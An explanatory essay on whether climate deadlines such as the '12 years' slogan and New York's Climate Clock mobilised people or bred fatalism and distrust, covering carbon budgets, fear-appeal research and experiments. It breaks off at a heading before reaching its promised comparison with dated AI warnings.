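# Did climate deadlines mobilise people or make them fatalistic and distrustful, and would dated AI warnings do the same?

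## What were the climate deadlines, and where did the numbers come from?

A climate deadline is a date by which, according to a warning, people must act on global warming or lose the chance to avoid some stated harm. Campaigners had long used such dates, but the dates became a fixture of news and politics in October 2018, when a United Nations panel published a report on holding warming to 1.5°C and newspapers told readers that 12 years remained. Two years later, two artists put a countdown on the side of a building in Manhattan. The people who spread these numbers hoped that a date would move the public to act. Critics expected despair, and then disbelief once the dates had passed. Some warnings about artificial intelligence now include dates too, which makes it useful to know who was right about the climate deadlines.

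People in this debate conflate two kinds of date. An *action deadline* is a date by which people must act to avoid a stated harm or threshold, as in "return the form by Friday." A *forecast date* is a date by which somebody predicts an event will happen, either whatever people do or on stated conditions, as in "it will rain by Friday." On Saturday anyone can check whether it rained, but a missed action deadline is harder to check because the harm may be years away.

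### The report of October 2018

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The UN's environment and meteorology agencies set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member states. It reviews published research and reports where scientists agree and disagree, but does no research of its own.

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. They also invited the IPCC to work out what the lower figure would involve. The IPCC (2018) announced the resulting report on 8 October 2018. Its 91 authors and review editors drew on more than 6,000 scientific references. Before newspapers reported the numbers, government delegates had gone through the summary line by line and approved it in Incheon, South Korea. That session had more than 500 participants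 from over 130 countries, according to IISD (2018), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations.

In the summary of *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) estimated that human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.0°C and was adding around 0.2°C a decade. They forecast that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at that rate. At 0.2°C a decade, the remaining half a degree would take 25 years, until the early 2040s. The range is wide because both inputs are uncertain.

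The other finding concerns emissions. Allen and colleagues looked at modelled pathways, meaning possible courses of emissions through the century, with little (less than 0.1°C) or no *overshoot*. Overshoot is a period in which warming exceeds a limit before, on some pathways, falling back below it. In the pathways they looked at, net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero, when removals from the air balance remaining human emissions, around 2050. These are mid-range values, and the central half of the pathways show cuts of 40 to 60% by 2030. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of about 25% by 2030 and net zero around 2070.

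The 2030 cut is therefore a deadline for action only if governments want to keep warming at or very near 1.5°C. Governments that miss it can still aim for 2°C, or overshoot 1.5°C and try to bring the temperature back down later, which would mean relying more on carbon-removal techniques that nobody has proven at large scale.

The year 2030 therefore appears in the summary both as the earliest year in the range for reaching 1.5°C and as a point on an emissions curve. In *Threshold, budget and deadline*, Asayama (2021) traced how IPCC concepts enter politics and argued that 2030 came to be seen as a make-or-break date for the climate, largely without the IPCC intending it.

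### How 2030 became "12 years"

Twelve years separate 2018 and 2030, but the IPCC's press release did not give that figure. The closest it came was a remark by Debra Roberts, one of the panel's co-chairs, that the next few years were probably the most important in human history. On the same day, the panel's Twitter account quoted another co-chair, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who called net zero by 2050 the most important finding and added that what happened between 2018 and 2030 was "critical". Transcend's *Global Warming Report, an ‘Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call’ Warns UN Chief* reproduced the post.

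Newspapers worked out the number of years left. In the *Guardian*, Watts's *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018) opened with a fairly careful sentence, which said that a dozen years remained for keeping warming to 1.5°C and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen drought, floods, extreme heat and poverty. The headline replaced the temperature target with "catastrophe". Carbon Brief's release-day round-up, *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018), reports that the *Washington Post* gave the world "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control and that the BBC described a "final call". Researchers soon began to study the media's part in making the deadline, including Boykoff and Pearman (2019) in *Now or Never*, published in the journal *One Earth*.

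Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, described how the scientists' message changed as people shortened it in Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)*, published in August 2019. Researchers say the world must be on a realistic path towards a carbon-free economy by 2030. Somebody shortens that to emissions falling by half in a decade, and somebody else shortens it again to "12 years left". Denning thought the phrase had a grain of truth but was so simplified that it suggested carrying on as normal for 11 years, after which the world ends.

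Politicians repeated the deadline in different forms. Bernie Sanders, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in August 2019 that fewer than 11 years remained to transform the energy system if Americans were to leave a "healthy and habitable" planet. His version kept both the action required and the condition attached to it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the IPCC report in June 2019 and, as Asayama recounts, described 1.5°C as the threshold of irreversible climate disruption, which is much closer to a cliff edge than to a schedule.

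As Sanders's 11 shows, a *time-left frame* ("12 years left") has to be updated every year, while a *date frame* ("by 2030") does not. Anyone who repeats an old time-left figure gets the date wrong.

### What 2030 can mean

People who repeated the number might have meant a milestone on an emissions pathway, the year the world would use up its carbon budget, or the year catastrophe would begin.

The IPCC authors did write the 2030 milestone, but they gave it less weight than the headlines did. Drew Shindell of Duke University, a lead author of the chapter on cutting emissions, told Inside Climate News that mid-century was the more significant target date. He said 2030 mattered because, without a good start in the 2020s, the world could not reach net zero by mid-century at a reasonable cost. Emissions would fall continuously along the way, and 2030 is simply a round-numbered year at which to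 measure them.

The budget reading appeared within days, in the headline of the World Economic Forum's *The world will exceed its "carbon budget" in 12 years* (2018). A *carbon budget* is the carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated level. The idea works because, as RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, explains, warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that humanity has ever emitted. Fix the temperature and you have fixed the total. In rough form:

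remaining budget = (1.5°C − warming so far − warming expected from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne of CO2

Allen and colleagues gave four values for the carbon budget left at the end of 2017, ranging from 420 to 770 gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes). The value depends on the chosen chance of success and the method of measuring global temperature. The world was emitting about 42 Gt a year. At that rate, the smallest budget would last 10 years and the largest a little over 18, so the budget would run out between 2028 and 2036. The year 2030 falls within that range, but none of the four values gives it as the end date.

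Each value is also very uncertain, and a date calculated from it could be off by about as many years as remain. With only about half a degree of warming left before the limit, a small correction to the estimate of past warming changes the budget a great deal. Allen and colleagues put this source of error alone at 250 Gt either way, or about six years of emissions. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions adds another 400 Gt either way, or more than nine years of emissions.

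The budget could run out around 2030, while the pathways reach net zero only around 2050, because the earlier date assumes that emissions don't fall. The pathways, including their 45% milestone, assume that cuts start at once. At a constant 42 Gt a year, 420 Gt is gone in 10 years. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero, they average half the starting rate, and the same 420 Gt lasts 20 years. A budget of 580 Gt, the IPCC's figure for an even chance on the same temperature measure, lasts nearly 28 years on a straight line, to about 2045. Steeper early cuts, or removing carbon dioxide from the air, would make it last longer.

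The report does not support the claim that catastrophe would begin in 2030. Allen and colleagues rated the risks at 1.5°C as higher than those in 2018 and lower than those at 2°C, and the harms they list grow with temperature. Coral reefs decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean loses its summer ice about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. The closest thing to a threshold in the summary is in the polar ice sheets, where instabilities that raise the sea by several metres could begin at around 1.5°C to 2°C. That rise would take hundreds to thousands of years, and Allen and colleagues gave no year for its start.

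Climate scientists made the same correction in public. Daniel Swain of UCLA told Inside Climate News that no scientist claims a habitable climate depends on a "magical threshold". Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University defended the science behind the 2030 date and blamed the controversy on people who treat a timetable for cutting carbon as a threshold for disaster. The essay *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* argued that it will never be too late to reduce emissions.

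Some of the confusion predates the headlines. Since 2001 the IPCC has published a chart, nicknamed the "burning embers", whose bars shade from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises, with purple added later for very high risk. The designers deliberately blurred the colours to show that risk increases gradually, but Asayama notes that some readers still saw hard lines.

### The Climate Clock

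The best-known display of a climate deadline went up in New York on 19 September 2020. The artists Gan Golan and Andrew Boyd created it using *Metronome*, a public artwork on Union Square whose 15-digit electronic display had told the time for more than 20 years. At 3:20 that afternoon, the display showed a message that the Earth had a deadline, then began counting down from 7 years, 103 days, 15 hours, 40 minutes and 7 seconds (Moynihan, 2020, *A New York Clock That Told Time Now Tells the Time Remaining*, *New York Times*).

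The clock showed the time remaining in red, called the "deadline", and the share of the world's energy from renewable sources in green, called the "lifeline". The makers said the lifeline had to reach 100% before the deadline reached zero, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Clock in New York Counts Down the Time Remaining*. Climate Clock's *What Is A Lifeline?* says the deadline shows when people need to act and the lifelines show what they need to do. The project has since added other lifelines, such as land under Indigenous management and money committed to fossil fuel divestment. Climate Clock's *Our Timeline* puts the renewable share at 13.5%.

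Taken literally, the makers' rule would require an entirely renewable energy supply within about seven years. That is far stricter than the science they cite. In the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways, renewables supply 70 to 85% of electricity in 2050, and electricity is only part of the energy supply.

The red number came from the Mercator Research Institute on Global Commons and Climate Change (MCC) in Berlin, which ran a Carbon Clock on its website. Golan and Boyd named the Doomsday Clock as an influence, but the two devices work differently. The board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the hands of the Doomsday Clock by judgement. The Carbon Clock does a division:

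time left = remaining budget ÷ yearly emissions

After the 2018 report, the MCC set the budget at 420 Gt of CO2, the IPCC's figure for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and emissions at 42 Gt a year. At that rate the budget lasts 10 years from the start of 2018, until 1 January 2028. The artists' countdown showed seven years, 103 days and some hours on 19 September 2020, so it ends on the same day.

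The clock now runs out in July 2029 because it uses a newer IPCC budget. The IPCC published new estimates in August 2021, and the MCC (2021) reset its clock to 400 Gt counted from the start of 2020. The old budget was 420 Gt counted from two years earlier. The world emitted around 85 Gt in those two years, which would have left 335 Gt at the start of 2020. The new budget was therefore 65 Gt larger, which adds about a year and a half at 42 Gt a year. The institute attributed the increase to advances in method, and none of it came from emissions cuts.

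*That’s how fast the Carbon Clock is ticking*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which now runs the clock, puts emissions at 42.2 Gt a year. At that rate, 400 Gt would last nine and a half years, until late June 2029. The clock runs out a few weeks later, in July, because it allows for the pandemic dip in emissions in 2020 before returning to the 2019 rate.

The deadline on the MCC's clock had been revised before. Common Dreams (2017) reported in January 2017 that the clock had one year left. The MCC says it had run out shortly before the 2018 report added about nine years.

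The choice of probability affects the date more than any of these updates. MCC staff chose a budget that gives a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Accepting an even chance allows a larger budget, and so a later date. That budget is 500 Gt from 2020, according to e-mc2.gr's *Earth's carbon budget for 1.5°C will be exhausted by 2029, says IPCC*. David Usher's *Adding the Metric of Time to the Global Warming Conversation* describes another countdown, also called the Climate Clock, that uses the same 500 Gt. The dates below assume constant emissions of 42 Gt a year for the 2018 budgets and 42.2 Gt a year for the 2021 budgets.

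| IPCC budget for 1.5°C | Chance of staying below | Counted from | Lasts | Runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 Gt (2018, air temperature) | 66% | January 2018 | 10.0 years | January 2028 |
| 580 Gt (2018, air temperature) | 50% | January 2018 | 13.8 years | October 2031 |
| 570 Gt (2018, mixed air and sea temperature) | 66% | January 2018 | 13.6 years | July 2031 |
| 770 Gt (2018, mixed air and sea temperature) | 50% | January 2018 | 18.3 years | May 2036 |
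| 400 Gt (2021) | 67% | January 2020 | 9.5 years | June 2029 (July with the 2020 dip) |
| 500 Gt (2021) | 50% | January 2020 | 11.8 years | November 2031 |

Accepting even odds of meeting the climate target, instead of two-in-three odds, makes the deadline two to five years later. A campaigner could take either an earlier or a later date from the same reports without misquoting them.

Since 2021 researchers have cut their estimates. In 2023 a team halved the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C to 250 Gt, which at current emissions runs out early in 2029. The main reason, according to the NZ Herald, was better accounting for aerosols, the sooty particles that cool the air a little and that countries are now cleaning up. The PIK clock uses only IPCC figures, so its July 2029 deadline has not changed. On the 2023 estimate, that deadline gives slightly worse than even odds of staying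 below 1.5°C, but the clock is still labelled as giving a two-in-three chance. National Sustainability News' *Three years of carbon budget left* gives 130 Gt from the start of 2026, or about three years. Climate Action's *Just Three Years Left of Carbon Budget to Stay Below 1.5°C* reported the same figure from the previous year's edition of the same assessment. A year's emissions should have reduced it by some 40 Gt, so either the estimate has gone up again or somebody carried over an old number.

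When the clock reaches zero, nothing observable will happen that day. The PIK researchers point out that the world would not necessarily be 1.5°C warmer at that moment, partly because temperature lags behind emissions. They also list the uncertainties that a display counting in seconds tends to hide, including how sensitive the climate is and how other greenhouse gases will change.

By the definitions above, the red number is a forecast date, the day the budget runs out if emissions stay constant. Calling it a deadline turns it into an action deadline, but an odd one, because waiting until the final day to act would achieve nothing. Boyd told Reuters that the clock was not an invitation to wake up in seven years and start.

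Climate Clock's *A Global Deadline* adds that cutting emissions would make the time on the clock grow. Any cut slows the countdown, but the time left increases only if emissions fall each year by a larger fraction than one divided by the years remaining. With seven years on the clock, they would have to fall by more than 14% a year. The display would not show the change immediately, because the MCC fixed the pace of the countdown until its next update.

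### Three effects to test

Supporters of deadlines predicted *mobilisation*, meaning a rise in action or in support for action, such as protest, donation, voting or backing for a policy. Anyone who says that a date worked should be able to show such a rise and give a reason to think the date caused it.

Critics predicted *fatalism*, the belief that action can no longer make a difference. It is easy to confuse with *pessimism*, the expectation that people will not do enough. A pessimist who is sure that governments will miss the 2030 milestone may well keep marching, thinking that every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air does some good, whereas a fatalist sees no point in marching. The clock's makers were evidently worried about fatalism, since they state on the same page as the countdown that it will never be too late for meaningful action.

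Critics also predicted distrust. If a date passes and the world looks much as it did, people may stop believing whoever announced it and may discount the next warning too. A *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in belief or response caused by earlier warnings that seemed false. Warnings can seem false because people misunderstood them. The IPCC never claimed that catastrophe would start in 2030, but a listener who thought it did will judge it by that claim in 2031.

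## Why might a deadline spur people on, discourage them or cost the speaker trust?

The case for deadlines begins with *psychological distance*, which is how remote something feels, whether because it is far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to other people. People tend to think about remote things in general terms and near things in practical ones, so a threat set in 2100 may worry somebody without changing what she does this year. *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?* (Wilson and Orlove, 2019), a review of research on time pressure and decisions, cites work suggesting that climate change doesn't feel urgent to people unless somebody spells out the time pressure, which a date does.

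*Does Climate Urgency Lead to Climate Action?* (2021), a Columbia Climate School article by the same two researchers, gives an example from Kiribati, a Pacific island nation. Village elders and leaders considering climate adaptation projects there engaged more with projects for problems two generations away than with those for problems three or four generations away. Nobody had given them a deadline, though, so the example supports the idea that people engage more with nearer problems, but it is little evidence about the effect of countdowns.

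Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), some of the sharpest critics of deadlines, granted in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that degrees and gigatonnes convey little urgency to non-experts, whereas everybody has experienced running out of time.

The makers of the Climate Clock also argue that a deadline can help groups coordinate. In Climate Clock's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they say they want every country on a shared timeline, and they want citizens to use the clock to hold politicians and chief executives to account. Golan, one of the two artists, told CBS News that clocks in public squares, classrooms and corporate lobbies, "all showing the same number", could give everyone a shared understanding. A date can help people coordinate even if it is slightly wrong, just as a meeting time works as long as everyone has the same one. But campaigners don't all use the same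 date. Two countdowns called the Climate Clock use different carbon budgets, and the New York display has itself moved from 2028 to 2029.

Climate Clock's makers also appeal to their own experience. Their proposal for synchronised clocks around the world got no response for a year. Then Greta Thunberg, the Swedish campaigner, asked for a portable clock to take to the UN nine days later, and they built one in time. "Nobody does anything unless they're under a deadline," Climate Clock concluded. But that deadline applied to a small team with a job it could finish, and Thunberg was going to give her speech that day with or without a clock. The countdown in Union Square applies to everybody, for work that will take decades, and nothing visible happens when it reaches zero.

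If dates work by making the threat feel near, people who hear a dated warning should find climate change more pressing, and then do more about it, than people who hear the same warning without a date. The date could fail to make climate change feel more pressing, or the added urgency could fail to lead to action. Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021), in *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, point to the second failure. If dates work by giving groups a common target, campaigns and governments should adopt the same date and time their demands to it. A movement that grew while ignoring the date would be evidence against this second explanation.

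### How much pressure is too much?

According to Wilson and Orlove, motivation and creativity rise and then fall as time pressure increases. Under very little pressure, a task doesn't hold people's attention. Moderate pressure helps them set goals and reach them. Under extreme pressure, stress distracts them and they spend much of their effort monitoring the task instead of doing it.

Cape Town's drought shows that a deadline can both spur people to act and make them panic. By 2017 the city had nearly used up its drinking water, and officials and community groups campaigned for conservation as "Day Zero", when the taps would run dry, came closer. Columbia Climate School reports that residents cut their daily demand by around half, while some panicked, hoarding water from springs and fighting over it. The case is encouraging for deadlines, but it was an easy one because the harm was local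 and close, and everyone in the city knew what to do about it.

An inverted U can fit almost any result, because a researcher can explain a warning that works by saying the pressure was moderate and one that backfires by saying it was too high. To test the idea, the researcher would have to measure how much pressure people felt and predict beforehand where the curve would turn. Wilson and Orlove themselves say it is unclear whether patterns from research on time pressure hold for climate decisions, which involve long delays and require cooperation.

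### Fear with and without a remedy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the *extended parallel process model* in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening people into healthier habits sometimes fails or backfires.

According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), a person who hears a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but few people took it because they didn't think they were at risk.

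If the threat seems serious, she then judges whether anything would help. This depends on self-efficacy, the belief that she can carry out the recommended action, and *response efficacy*, the belief that an action, her own or a group's, would reduce the threat. When both are high, she tries to reduce the danger. In Witte's example, somebody who knows she could get skin cancer starts wearing sunscreen. When either is low, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or deciding that somebody is manipulating her. Witte gives the example of someone thinking "it's too late for me". In both cases, she reacts more strongly the greater the threat seems.

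The switch happens at what Witte called the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high perceived efficacy never reach this point, so a scarier message motivates them more, while people with low perceived efficacy reach it at once. People in between respond more as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

In that middle case the threat grows while efficacy stays the same. A climate countdown could increase the threat and reduce efficacy, because as the date approaches the harm feels closer and there is less time to prevent it. Once the date has passed, anybody who took "too late" literally would think nothing useful can be done. If that's right, the same deadline could mobilise people in 2018 and discourage them in 2028.

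The clock's makers say they want a beacon of action, "not despair", and they put a lifeline beside the deadline. This roughly follows Witte's advice to pair every warning with a remedy. Whether the lifeline convinces people that the remedy would work depends on the number it shows. People may give up if they see how far the renewable share has to climb before the deadline.

Witte built her model for risks that people can reduce themselves, such as by wearing sunscreen, but no household can cut global emissions by 45%. In *New York’s Climate Clock Sparks Contrasting Views* (In Our Nature), the activist Lauren Ritchie complained that the clock puts guilt and responsibility on individuals who have few resources to change anything. For climate change, the relevant belief is mostly about what groups and governments can achieve, and a person can feel powerless alone while trusting a movement to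 make progress.

The model is also awkward to apply to protest, because Witte lists angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial and avoidance. By that rule, a pupil on climate strike is controlling fear just as much as a pupil who refuses to read about the climate. Anyone who applies the model to climate deadlines therefore has to decide beforehand that protest counts as action.

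If the fatalism argument is right, people who hear a deadline should lose some faith that action works, and do less as a result. The drop should be largest among those who already had doubts, and a credible remedy should shrink it. The argument fails if people's faith in action holds up, or if it falls and they act anyway. As with the inverted U, researchers can explain any result if they locate the critical point only after seeing it. Specialists still disagree about the basic effect of frightening messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks they mostly provoke defensiveness, and another that finds they improve attitudes and behaviour.

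### The argument against deadline-ism

*Deadline-ism* is the critics' name for the habit of presenting climate change as a problem with a fixed final date for action. Mike Hulme, a geographer now at Cambridge, was using the word by December 2016. Hulme (2016), in *Deadline-ism*, looked back at a countdown that had just expired and asked what it was now too late for. Hulme (2019), in *Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?*, also asked for whom it was too late. A date that is too late to save a coral reef may leave plenty of time to protect a city.

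Hulme also co-wrote a 2019 commentary with Asayama and three others, which traces how the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change became a deadline. In 1992 governments signed a UN treaty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without putting a number on it. Support for 2°C as the limit grew from the mid-1990s, and 1.5°C was added in 2015. Scientists then translated the temperature into a carbon budget, which shifted the focus from annual emissions to the total the world can emit. Finally, they estimated a range for the time left before warming reaches 1.5°C, and the slogan used only the low end. By then, the deadline looked like a matter of fact, though it rested on a political judgement about how much risk to accept.

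Politicians can meet a deadline or move it, and Asayama and colleagues expect many to move it. Politicians could let the temperature overshoot 1.5°C and count the deadline from when it comes back down. Or they could turn to solar geoengineering, reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, which could stop the warming quickly while carbon dioxide went on building up. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time, because psychologists have found that people who are short of something focus on it, neglect other things and borrow too much. The geoengineering would have to continue indefinitely unless carbon dioxide were removed on a large scale.

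The commentary also objects to the politics of emergency. A call for emergency action doesn't specify the action, so people with other aims can use it to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government.

The most serious objection Asayama and colleagues raise is that deadlines may make people cynical and less likely to believe climate scientists. A countdown suggests a sudden disaster, whereas the harms of climate change are more likely to arrive slowly and unevenly, so people may lose trust when the date passes without the disaster they expected. Asayama and colleagues add that alarming deadlines appeal mostly to people who are already worried and put others off.

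They therefore ask the IPCC to publicly challenge the claim that science gives the world only 12 years. They argue that the panel's report helped create the slogan and that its silence looks like agreement. They accept that activists might then accuse the panel of being political, but they think its work is political anyway and that it should stop hiding behind neutrality.

The August 2019 commentary overstates the silence of scientists. The IPCC may have kept quiet, but several climate scientists had already corrected the slogan by then, including Myles Allen, whom the commentary cites. The trust argument also depends on whom people blame. Disappointed listeners might stop believing newspapers or campaigners but still believe scientists. If people who remember a deadline trust climate scientists as much after it passes as they did before, the cry-wolf part of the argument is wrong.

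Some researchers would also dispute how gradual the harms will be. Lenton (2019), in *Tipping points too risky to bet against*, argued that warming of 1 to 2°C could push parts of the climate system past a tipping point, and that this helps to justify talk of an emergency. That risk is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't provide a date, because nobody knows exactly which temperature would trigger a tipping point or when the world would reach that temperature.

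### Scarce time and narrow policy

In a column for *The Times*, Hulme (2023) put more weight on what deadlines do to policy. He argued that if time is short, any action that reduces emissions will do, and governments stop asking what else it does. A minister judged on carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 has little reason to start a railway that opens in 2035, or to ask who pays for a fuel tax. Hulme would present risk as rising with every tenth of a degree of warming, rather than as a cliff edge.

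Research on time pressure gives him some support. According to Wilson and Orlove, hurried people rely more on rules of thumb, and negative emotions tend to narrow the range of actions people consider. Some people who like working fast also fall back on methods that worked before, even in new situations. Wilson and Orlove add that in politics, talk of an emergency can cut short debate about alternatives and make a big technical fix look inevitable. They support this political claim mostly with argument, and they noted that official interest in geoengineering seemed so far to be only indirect.

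Their clearest example of haste is the response to a wildfire. In July 2011, fires closed in on a remote Indigenous community in northern Ontario, and emergency managers had no time to think their plans through. Columbia Climate School describes how the managers flew members of the same family to shelters in towns hundreds of kilometres apart, then switched to a full evacuation, which added to the confusion. A government with 12 years has far more time to consider its options. It may still make narrow choices, but it could not easily blame them on a lack of time to think.

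Hulme also says that deadlines cause panic and disengagement. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they produce rushed, narrow policy, which requires somebody in power to act on them. Both could be true if ministers rushed while voters despaired, but each claim would then need its own evidence. If governments mostly ignored the 2030 milestone, that would count against the worry about haste, however many people felt hopeless.

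George Hayes (2021), writing as a student of environmental policy at Cambridge, thought in *The climate emergency* that deadlines and emergency language were useful for mobilising people but bad for designing policy. He accepted that they capture attention and credited them with some of the recent political action. However, the two uses are hard to keep apart because campaigners and ministers don't have separate audiences.

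### Before the date and after it

Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford and a lead author of the 2018 IPCC report, supported the school strikes but was alarmed by their slogans. A colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children. Allen said scientists hesitate to correct such claims because people who want to dismiss the whole problem seize on the correction.

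In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) told climate protesters that "12 years" is wrong if it means that chaos begins in 2030. Even if warming reaches 1.5°C that early, he argued, the extra quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the strikers, who would be taxpayers by then. "And what will they think then?" he asked.

If the slogan means that people have 12 years to act, it suggests they can wait. Allen replied that they have to start now and may still fail. Missing the 2030 cut would not make further cuts pointless, either. Each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may have to remove later. At £200 a tonne, towards the low end of Allen's range, removing it would cost £8 trillion. An average European parent emits about seven tonnes a year and would owe £1,400. Costing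 the problem by the tonne protects response efficacy, the belief that action helps, in a way a deadline can't, because avoiding a tonne is worth as much in 2031 as in 2029.

Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, made a similar complaint about the New York clock. He told In Our Nature that he feared complacency now and nihilism once the deadline passes. The complacency is ordinary procrastination, which uses up the remaining carbon budget. On the IPCC's smallest 2018 budget, waiting five years would halve the time available for a steady decline to zero, from 20 years to 10. If Schmidt is right about procrastination, action should stay flat after the announcement and increase near the date, so a surge straight after the announcement would be evidence against him.

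When the clock reaches zero, its makers plan to run a media campaign about what passing 1.5°C means, then start a new countdown to another limit, such as 2°C. That makes sense to anyone who understands the clock as a budget, because there is a second budget. Hulme sees the new countdown as the central problem, because he thinks the public will believe only so many moments of decision and that repeated last chances end in cynicism, despair or apathy.

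### When is it rational to stop believing?

It can be fair for a listener to trust a source less after one of its warnings fails. Suppose she is 80% sure that a source is reliable, and thinks that warnings fail 30% of the time if they come from reliable sources and 80% of the time if they come from unreliable ones. After one failed warning, she should be only 60% sure that the source is reliable.

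Imagine 100 sources that look like this one to her. By her own estimate 80 are reliable, and 24 of those (30%) would have failed. The other 20 are unreliable, and 16 of those (80%) would have failed. That makes 40 failures, 24 of them from reliable sources, so her trust should fall to 24 in 40, or 60%. After a second failure, 7.2 reliable and 12.8 unreliable sources remain among the 20 that have failed twice, and her trust falls to 36%. In general:

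new trust = (old trust × 0.3) ÷ (old trust × 0.3 + (1 − old trust) × 0.8)

| Failed warnings so far | Trust that the source is reliable | Chance that its next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | 17% | 29% |

The right-hand column falls more slowly than trust and can't drop below 20%, because even unreliable sources are right 20% of the time in this example. A 20% chance of disaster is still worth acting on if acting is a small burden by comparison. So she could lose nearly all her trust in the source and still have good reason to heed it, though real people may not be so patient.

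The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that she knows both failure rates, that each source's rate stays the same, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that she blames the right source. If she treats the IPCC and a headline writer as one source, she will trust the IPCC less when the headline proves wrong.

Above all, the sum assumes that she counts the passed date as a failure. Her trust should fall after a quiet 2031 if she took 2030 to be the start of catastrophe. But if she took it to be a milestone for cutting emissions, she would expect a quiet 2031 whether or not the source was reliable, so her trust should stay at 80%. She could also mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. Cape Town never reached Day Zero, partly because residents had used so much less water, so it would be wrong to trust officials less for having warned of it.

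## What do experiments with deadlines and alarming messages show?

In an experiment that Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse published in 2021, people who read that 12 years remained to avoid a climate catastrophe became more confident that action would help. Critics of the 12-year slogan had expected the opposite. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, the researchers recruited more than 1,000 people from an online survey panel and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read a news article that gave the deadline, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the third read nothing.

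Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat and were more in favour of making it a government priority. They also believed more strongly that their own actions and collective action could make a difference. The refuting article strengthened both beliefs too. Kohl suggested this may be because it told readers that action makes a difference whenever people take it. Only the deadline article increased support for political action compared with reading nothing. Kohl and Stenhouse found no evidence that the deadline made people disengage.

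This counts against the fatalism argument, which predicts that a deadline will weaken readers' faith in action. Kohl and Stenhouse tested a strong form of the slogan, in which abrupt catastrophe follows a missed deadline. That claim goes well beyond anything the IPCC wrote.

One possible reason for the result is that "12 years to act" also reassures readers that people can still prevent the disaster. That reassurance weakens as the number of years falls. If deadlines motivate people when they are distant but discourage them as they approach, Kohl and Stenhouse tested theirs when it was more likely to motivate.

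The reported outcomes don't include trust in scientists, journalists or anyone else, so the experiment provides evidence about mobilisation and fatalism but not about the cry-wolf effect.

### What the deadline itself did

Comparing the deadline article with no article makes it hard to tell how much the deadline contributed. Spending a few minutes thinking about climate change while reading almost any article on it might make it feel more pressing. Some readers may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

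The refuting article provides a partial comparison, because its readers had been thinking about climate change too. Their faith in action also rose, so the deadline is probably not what raised it. The experiment found that only the deadline article raised support for political action, but this doesn't show that the articles had different effects. Their effects could have been nearly the same size, with one just large enough for the experiment to detect and the other just too small. Crediting the deadline would require comparing the two articles directly, and even that would compare asserting a deadline with denying one. The experiment lacked a group that read the deadline article with the date removed.

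In *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 76 American experiments on climate messages and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw a message would hold a more concerned view than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52 times in 100, when 50 would mean no effect. Rode and colleagues also found that messages shifted support for policies less easily than belief in climate change.

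An effect of that size is hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect if

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 2,500 people in each group. If Kohl and Stenhouse's three groups were of similar size, each had around 350, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.21. With luck, an effect of 0.15 would also have been statistically significant. So the effects they reported were probably at least about twice the average for climate messages. Either the deadline article was unusually persuasive, or chance made its effect look bigger than it is, which often happens when a fairly small study finds an effect. Until someone repeats the experiment with more people, we can be more confident about the direction of the effect than about its size.

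The experiment may also understate the slogan's effect. By 2021, many people in the group that read nothing had presumably already seen the slogan in the news or on a placard. If so, Kohl and Stenhouse could measure only the effect of seeing it again.

### A date against no date

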